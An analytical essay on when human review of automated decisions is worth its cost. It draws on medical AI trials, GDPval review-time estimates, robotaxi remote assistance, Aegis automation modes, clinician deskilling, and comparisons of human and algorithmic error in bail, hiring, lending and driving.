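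Emanuel and colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they blame both algorithm aversion and lost skill, and that they compare medicine with chess. An unaided human last beat a computer at chess in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone were beating teams of people and computers.

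Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. Google and Microsoft also ran some of the studies the article cites, on their own systems.

The third step matters most for the doctor's veto, and the evidence for it is uneven. The article relies partly on the general meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people lowered the accuracy of AI systems that were better than they were. It also cites a review of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, which found that AI can help doctors, but that doctors and AI together rarely did better than both doctors alone and AI alone. A doctor who adds nothing to the AI's accuracy may be wasting her time, but she isn't making care worse. The trial by Everett and colleagues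 fits this weaker conclusion, while the one by Goh and colleagues fits the stronger conclusion that doctors reduce the AI's accuracy. The difference between the two trials also suggests that the loss depends on how doctors and AI work together, so involving a doctor may not always cause it.

Other research is more favourable to teams of doctors and AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits. This is compatible with the *JAMA* article if the benefit is an improvement over doctors alone. On some tasks, doctors and AI together clearly do best. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that doctors revised earned one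 of the top ratings, compared with 65% of explanations written by doctors alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. A doctor revising a text can keep what is good and change the rest, which she can't do when she has to choose between two diagnoses.

### What critics answered

Sumant Ranji, a doctor, objects in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (Ranji) that most of the evidence measures processes instead of outcomes. He compares the debate with decades of efforts to improve hospital care, which often improved measurable steps without making patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support led to better records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. Because that trial tested AI as a support for clinicians, it isn't evidence about AI acting alone, but it does give reason to doubt that the higher scores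 of doctors with AI, such as those in the 70-doctor trial, would help patients.

The American Medical Association rejects the *JAMA* article's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that doctors have to be in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The association's new framework describes human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of doctors. This is mainly an argument about what medicine is, so better accuracy figures would not settle it.

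According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wired*'s reporting, Whyte also objected that some of the cited studies were simulations, not blinded trials, and that some contradicted the article's conclusion. Emanuel replied that the article is a forecast about four years from now, when AI will be far ahead of doctors. He may well be right, but a forecast does not justify removing a doctor's veto over the systems hospitals use today.

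Robert Wachter, a doctor and author whose book the *JAMA* article criticises, accepts more of the argument. He agrees that AI will often do better when someone has already selected the facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he says patients usually don't know which facts matter, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when members of the public described a case to it than when it received a written summary. He published a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the Oxford participants were passing on someone else's symptoms, and that one of them described "the worst headache" of a patient's life as a bad headache, a mistake they say a real patient would not have made. They add that Google's medical AI was better than doctors at drawing out the complaints of actors who played patients.

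The best evidence against having doctors check AI diagnoses comes from 461 real online urgent-care visits. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. On average, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes the limits of what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and the doctors who graded the recommendations were not blinded. In 21% of cases, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything. Someone still had to treat those patients, so the study is better evidence for letting AI decide when it is confident than for doing without doctors.

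Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the 2024 trial, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but think doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). The same diagnosis can call for different treatment depending on a patient's circumstances and willingness to take risks, and a diagnostic score doesn't measure how well a doctor or an AI weighs those factors.

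### How far simulated cases can justify removing the veto

The simulated cases are good evidence that AI systems diagnose more accurately than a generalist working alone, at least when the necessary information is available. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when a doctor can no longer stop a treatment. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that most of the wider research relies on simulated cases and does not establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

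Trials have found that doctors lower accuracy when they make every decision, but none of these trials tested a veto, so the finding does not carry over to doctors who can only object in limited cases. The doctors in the trials wrote the diagnosis themselves, with or without advice, and could replace a sound answer whenever they preferred their own. Under a limited veto, the AI's prescription would take effect unless a doctor objected, and she could object only for a reason the AI could not have known about, such as an allergy missing from the record or a patient who looks far sicker than his answers suggest. She would then override rarely, and mostly when she had information the AI lacked, which is when overrides tend to help.

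Diagnostic scores also give all mistakes of the same kind equal weight. If a doctor wrongly delays 50 sound prescriptions by a day and stops two that would have killed the patient, the share of correct decisions falls, but most people would think the veto worthwhile. A trial that uses simulated patients and counts only correct diagnoses will miss this benefit, as well as the harm done when a doctor blocks a treatment that would have saved a life.

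A randomised trial could compare doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI whose decisions a doctor can veto but not otherwise change, with patients' health as the outcome. Adding a fourth group without any veto would measure the veto's effect, but liability and regulation make that hard. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. The study will test the AI on real patients, but as described it will again leave out doctors working with the AI. Hospitals could learn something sooner by recording the AI's recommendation before the doctor sees it and following up the patients whose doctors changed it.

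The case for reducing a doctor's role is strongest for narrow, repeated decisions where researchers have tested the AI on real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial that the *JAMA* article cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. A clinic could let such a system change doses within limits set by a doctor, who would review only the patients who reach a limit or whose blood sugar does not respond. There is no comparable evidence yet for a patient with chest pain and an unclear history, so the doctor should keep her veto while the hospital measures how often she is right to use it.

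## What human review costs in time, money and skill

The benefits agency calculates that one review costs $5. If a caseworker costs the agency $50 an hour, that pays for six minutes of her time. The $5 leaves out the hours when she has nothing to review, her training, the harm to claimants who wait for her, and any work the software could have done in the meantime.

Leaving out even a small cost can change whether review appears to save money. In the example where reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of correct decisions, review saved $51,000 before staff costs, or $5.10 per claim, and $1,000 after them. If the caseworker has claims to review for only 80% of her paid hours, each review costs $6.25 instead of $5, and the $1,000 gain becomes a loss of $11,500.

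The agency can't fix this just by keeping her busier, because claims arrive unevenly. Suppose they arrive at random and her reviews vary in length around an average of six minutes. In a standard queueing model, a claim waits an average of 24 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time, and 114 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. A two-hour wait hardly matters for a housing benefit, so the agency can run its staff close to capacity, but a service that needs answers in seconds has to pay reviewers for time they spend waiting for cases.

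The EU's official cost estimate is plausible for a person who monitors a system, but not for one who approves every decision. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected organisations using a high-risk system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight. The supporting study, by Andrea Renda and colleagues, put oversight at €7,764 for a system costing €170,000, about a quarter of the compliance costs it counted. At €50 an hour, €8,000 pays for 1,600 six-minute reviews, while reviewing every one of 10,000 claims would cost €50,000. California's privacy agency estimated in 2024 that a draft package of rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. The package also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the total is a poor guide to the price of human review.

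### Why review limits the speed-up

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how much of a machine's speed remains once a person checks its work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, from professionals in 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, experts needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages, while GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes. OpenAI announced that leading models were "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, but Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that these figures count only the model's running time and fees.

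Assessing one piece of AI work took an expert 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore modelled an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time for the whole task, and w the share of drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the comparisons, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. If she keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, she finishes 1.39 times as fast.

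| Model | Drafts preferred to the expert's | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with review, one draft | Speed-up with review, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, producing drafts almost instantly, but using it slowed the expert down because she spent 109 minutes reviewing each draft and usually had to do the task anyway. With that review time, trying a single draft first saves time only if the expert can use more than about 28% of drafts.

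A better model can't remove the review time. Lijo applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Even if every GPT-5 draft were good enough, the expert would finish only 3.6 times as fast, or 3.7 times if drafts also appeared instantly. GPT-5 could write 24 more drafts during one review, but they are useful only if somebody has time to read them or can safely use them unread.

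Later models have moved towards this limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and worked more than 11 times as fast. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. Neither announcement includes review time. If review still takes 109 minutes and experts accept drafts that tie with their own, the formula gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 for GPT-5.2 and roughly 2 to 2.4 for GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, review would take up more than half of the remaining time.

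The 109-minute estimate for reviewing a draft may be too high for ordinary work, since the graders were comparing rival versions of the same task in detail. Patwardhan and colleagues also ignore the time a supervisor would spend checking a human expert's work. If that took 109 minutes too, GPT-5's speed-up with one draft would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. But they also favour GPT-5 by assuming that the expert spots every bad draft and by leaving out the damage from disasters. Graders called roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

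People can get past the limit by checking less, but then more errors get through. Lijo calculates the trade-off from an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's ability. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The 11.5 minutes saved were worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

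### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Robotaxi companies have cut the cost of supervision by changing what the supervisor does. A safety driver sits in the car and constantly watches the road, so each car needs one. Waymo, the largest American operator, instead has remote assistants who answer queries from the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

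Waymo's 3,000 cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, which at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour means that about 1,590 were moving at any moment. With 70 assistants on duty, that is about 23 moving cars per assistant, so putting a safety driver in each moving car would take about 23 times as many people. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock still takes about 294 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and training. Waymo also reports fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, so having this few assistants doesn't appear to have made the cars unsafe.

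The arrangement works because a car rarely has to wait for the answer. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares the message delays at the companies he questioned in 2026. Messages between Waymo's cars and its assistants take about 150 milliseconds one way to American centres and 250 to the Philippines, where about half of the assistants work. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds. May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. Motional's messages took 300 milliseconds from car to assistant and 80 back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Some research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but there is no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for giving advice.

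A remote assistant's thinking time matters more than the network delay. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds and 67 metres in five seconds. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds", during which the car keeps driving itself, and that most questions resolve themselves before anyone replies. Assistants are therefore too slow to prevent a collision, and the companies don't rely on them for that. They help when a car is stuck or its software has low confidence in what to do, and the car can usually stop safely if no one answers.

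Companies still need enough people for the busiest hour. Waymo plans staffing by city and time of day, and its shifts overlap. Zoox will put fewer robotaxis on the road if its assistants have too much to do, so a staff shortage leaves vehicles idle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes 12-hour day and night shifts for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks. According to the other companies' letters to Markey, May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Motional trains its staff for about 60 days. A Motional assistant who leaves after a year has therefore spent about a sixth of it in training.

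All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number would be misleading, because most requests never lead to advice, and would help competitors. The first objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to another figure Markey requested, the share of sessions that changed the car's driving plan. The published figures imply only that Waymo has about 1.8 minutes of assistant time per ride. People outside the company can't tell how much of that time assistants spend answering questions rather than waiting for them, so they can't tell how many assistants a larger fleet will need.

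Every company told the inquiry that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office presents this as evidence of the power that assistants have. It is one incident among millions of rides, but it shows that a person's advice can add errors even when the machine makes the final decision.

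### When waiting does the harm

A crew under missile attack has far less time to review a decision than someone helping a stranded robotaxi. A ship's radar may not detect a missile flying just above the waves until it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile would reach the ship in 83 seconds, and at three times that speed it would take 28 seconds.

Suppose the ship needs 25 seconds to fire an interceptor and see whether it hit, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. In 83 seconds the ship can make three attempts, and the missile gets through 2.7% of the time. If an officer makes no mistake but takes 20 seconds to approve the first launch, there is time for only two attempts, and the missile gets through 9% of the time. Against the faster missile, the same delay leaves no time for even one attempt.

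The US Navy's Aegis system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, lets the crew choose before an attack how much to leave to the computer. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) describes four modes. In "semi-automatic", people judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special", they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to act on them. In "automatic", people see the data but the system works without them. In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

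The crew can stop approving each shot and still keep some control, because they decide when the machine may act alone. In peacetime, near a busy air route, almost everything on the radar is harmless and a wrongful launch could kill hundreds of people, so waiting for approval is worth the risk. Waiting may not be worth the risk when the crew expects a missile attack. The danger is that the crew leaves the system in a wartime mode after the situation has changed.

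### Losing the skill to take over

Human review can also erode the reviewers' own skill, a loss that doesn't appear in a staffing budget. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an experienced operator who only monitors a machine gradually becomes an inexperienced one. Early automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the job by hand, but their successors would never have that chance.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it, and the researchers compared those from the first three months after the AI was introduced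 with colonoscopies from the three months before. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in how busy the clinics were may explain part of it, and three months is too short to show whether the loss grows or fades. These doctors also still performed the examinations themselves. People who only approve a machine's decisions get less practice, so they may lose more skill, though the study did not measure this.

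How much losing a skill matters depends on how it is used. If doctors need it only when the AI is out of order, on 2% of days, a 6-point fall in their detection rate on those days lowers the overall rate by 0.12 points, and a small benefit from the AI on the other days makes up for it. But a reviewer uses the same skill to judge whether the machine is right. If she loses it, her detection rate falls across all the cases she reviews, and the agency may not notice because she still approves decisions at the usual speed.

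Staff use some takeover skills only in training. Waymo's letter to Markey describes a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. At the time of the letter, nobody had used it on a real trip. The benefits agency could keep its caseworkers in practice by having them decide one claim in 20 by hand. At half an hour each, 500 claims would cost $12,500. If the caseworkers are right 90% of the time and the software 98%, using the caseworkers' decisions would also add 40 errors, costing $40,000. The agency could avoid most of these errors by having caseworkers decide before they see the software's answer, then reviewing the claims where the two differ. The caseworkers would also learn where they or the software tend to go wrong.

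### Making review cheaper

Reviewers spend much of their time finding the evidence, and software can do that part. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested this on debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A court can order someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit to pay by default, but only if the creditor's papers meet certain legal requirements. Court attorneys check up to 30,000 requests for these orders a year. The files average 55 pages, and the attorneys spend about four minutes on each request.

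The four-minute checks miss many errors. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. In one sample of 92 requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court rejected none of the six.

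The researchers built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and shows the exact quotation or table it relied on. They trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster, taking about 37 seconds instead of 49. The time savings were statistically significant for five of the seven requirements, where they ranged from 24% to 34%. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for one fact.

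The assisted students also did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, although the difference could be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, probably because they could check a quotation against the file in seconds. In the checking model described earlier, such quick checks shorten the average time to find an error, so a sensible reviewer lets fewer errors through. With Lijo's figures, cutting that time by a quarter would lower the share of finished work with a defect from 0.85% to 0.64%.

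Court attorneys already spend only four minutes on a case and know the requirements better than students do, so they may not be able to cut that time by a quarter. The students were also checking papers from creditors, not decisions by another AI system. If the benefits agency used similar models to decide claims and to help review them, both models might misread the shift worker's payslips in the same way.

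The agency would gain more from greater accuracy than from the time saved. When its reviewers wrongly change 3% of correct decisions, the agency loses $244,000 on review, and cutting review time by 26% would recover only $13,000 of that. In the Los Angeles experiment, the assistant also cut the share of cases that students wrongly rejected for the most serious kind of defect from 18% to 9%. Halving the agency's wrongful overrides would recover $147,000.

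## When human decisions are worse than machine decisions

Whether a person should keep control depends both on the machine's mistakes, which people tend to judge it by, and on the mistakes people make when they decide alone. In many routine predictions, people make more mistakes than a machine does.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes three failings in criminal justice that also occur in lending, hiring and benefits offices. Judges make mistaken predictions, releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. Their decisions fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Different judges also treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

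### How to measure error, bias and inconsistency

Researchers measure error by comparing decisions with what happened next, such as whether a borrower repaid. A benefit decision has no such outcome, so the agency would have to ask experienced staff to decide a sample of claims again with all the evidence.

Bias is harder to measure, because a gap between two groups may reflect a difference that should affect the decision, such as income. One solution is to submit fictitious cases that differ only in group. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that sent large companies about 83,000 fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. Researchers can't invent defendants for bail hearings,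 so they estimate error rates instead. If judges jail a larger share of Black than white defendants among those who would have come to court, they are treating equally safe people differently.

An organisation can measure inconsistency by giving several people the same cases. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%. One person's judgments of the same case can also vary. An earlier article by Kahneman and colleagues reports that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, their answers differed by 71% on average.

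An agency can estimate the minimum error rate of its caseworkers without knowing the right answers. If two caseworkers decide the same 100 claims and disagree on 20, at least one of them must be wrong each time. Between them they have made at least 20 errors in 200 decisions, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate may be higher, since both may have made the same mistake on some of the claims where they agreed.

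A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same inputs, though a chatbot may not. A consistent answer can still be wrong. If software averages irregular earnings badly, it will refuse every shift worker in the same position, whereas some caseworkers would have paid them.

### Simple formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6–16%.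 The experts' experience made no consistent difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and simulated letting it decide whom to release. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the study's main measure of "crime" is missed court dates. If the algorithm had jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would have fallen by up to 24.7%. It could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

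All three human failings appear in the results. The judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, made better decisions than they did, which suggests that when the judges departed from their usual practice, much of the variation was noise. Without racial constraints, the algorithm would have jailed a slightly higher proportion of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did. But when the researchers required it to release every racial group at the same rate, it would still have reduced crime by about 23%.

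These gains are simulated, and the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. The gains also depend on the court following the algorithm's recommendations, which the judges in the mid-Atlantic city often did not do. Judges may also care about things the simulation leaves out, such as whether a defendant has children at home. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm also reduced violent crime, so at least the judges were not accepting missed court dates in exchange for fewer violent offences.

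### Hiring and lending

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) describes a company that let an algorithm choose which applicants for white-collar jobs to interview. The algorithm's candidates were 14% more likely than those chosen by human screeners to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it.

Cowgill also explains how a machine trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. If screeners always reject applicants from lesser-known universities, the data contain no evidence of how such applicants perform, and the algorithm reproduces the bias. But if the screeners are inconsistent and occasionally accept some of them, the algorithm can learn that these applicants do well and correct for the bias.

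In a larger experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) automated only the interview. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then read or heard the results and made every hiring decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison included 53,660 applicants. Those interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and 18% more likely both to start the job and to stay at least a month. Recruiters had predicted the opposite, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

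Retention rose by more than offers did, with about 5% more people per offer still in the job a month later, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to weaker applicants. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can gather information better than a recruiter, but it can't show whether a machine would also choose better. One month in one type of job is also a limited test of whether someone was a good hire. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports two drawbacks of the new process: technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

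In the car-loan experiment mentioned earlier, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or to an algorithm that made the lending decision itself. The algorithm's loans were more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. This is among the cleanest evidence that a machine can decide better than people, because lenders can measure both outcomes and random assignment gave each side a similar mix of applicants.

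Automation can also reduce bias in lending. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines American loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had no financial reason to avoid any group they thought riskier. Black-owned businesses got their loans mainly from automated lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses. This was partly because automation removed human prejudice, but it also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks reach more places.

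### Waymo's crash record

The largest comparison for physical safety comes from driving. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have been in over the same distance in the same areas. They were also in 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag.

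The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this adjustment for serious-injury crashes, although human drivers probably fail to report some of those too.

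An independent study, *Rise of the Machines* (2026), found a smaller advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote it for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and it is unrelated to the car-loan paper of the same title. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars, so the researchers read the account of each crash and kept only the 22% for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers.

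In San Francisco, the size of Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without adjusting for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27, using a wider region that includes Oakland and giving no extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo's approach is fairer if its cars really do drive on more dangerous streets, but it relies on a model of how risk varies across the city. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers under both methods, so the existence of an advantage is more certain than its size.

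Injury comparisons also make driverless cars look safer than they are, because many of the cars are empty and nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had no one on board. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined driverless cars from several companies in crashes above a certain severity. Someone was injured in 28% of these, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars make an injury less likely when a crash happens, but they can't account for the fall in the number of crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

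Other critics object to using the average driver as the standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman would compare driverless cars with a "careful and competent" driver. The right standard depends on the decision. A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the drivers they would replace, including drunk ones. The 95% figure is less useful to a sober, careful person choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi.

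Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human-driven cars were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over their 271 million miles. Even if they had been in only two, luck could explain the difference. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so there is no comparable record for other companies, and Waymo's results are not evidence that their cars are safe without a driver.

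### The safety driver, then and now

A few years earlier, having a person behind the wheel made a large difference. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019 with a trained operator ready to take over. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done otherwise and how other road users would have reacted.

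The paper counts 47 contacts with another vehicle or person, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. Safety drivers avoided 27 of the 47 outright, or 57%. The usual figure is 62% (29 out of 47), but that includes two cases in which the car was still hit, only less hard. Most of the 47 were minor, and some were as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. But five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated, so the safety drivers' interventions mattered in serious crashes too. The estimate depends on Waymo's own models of how people brake and swerve.

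At the current rate, Waymo's 271 million miles include about 182 injury crashes, three of them serious. If safety drivers would still prevent 62% of crashes today, they would have prevented about 113 of these, including two serious ones. At an average of 15 miles an hour and an assumed $25 an hour, they would have cost about $450 million, or $4 million for each injury crash prevented. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at about $14 million, so even if both serious crashes had been fatal, preventing them would justify only about 6% of the cost. The real benefit would be smaller still, because 88 of the injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and a safety driver can do little about a car that hits hers from behind, and because she could be hurt in a crash herself.

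Like the benefits agency's reviewers, the safety driver has fewer errors to catch as the machine improves. Paying for a safety driver made sense in 2019 because nobody knew how rare serious crashes would be. The same reason still applies to a company without Waymo's record.

### When the machine repeats a mistake

A machine can also be wrong about a whole group at once. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those picked for extra care from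 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the cost predictions were accurate. A doctor reviewing one patient at a time probably would not have noticed it either. Software with this flaw harms patients wherever hospitals use it, so it can affect more people than one prejudiced doctor. But it is also easier to correct than a doctor's prejudice. Changing what the software predicted reduced the bias by 84%, and few training courses reduce people's bias that much.

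Better prediction can also benefit some groups less than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations of American mortgages that machine learning predicted defaults more accurately than older statistical models, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit. Overall figures can hide such differences. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies. Groups fared equally overall, but the audit found disparities at particular salaries and ages, and among people who belonged to more than one group.

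### Child-welfare workers who corrected the scores

People sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which families to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers hadn't been told which scores were wrong, but they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history. Independent information of this kind makes an override worthwhile.

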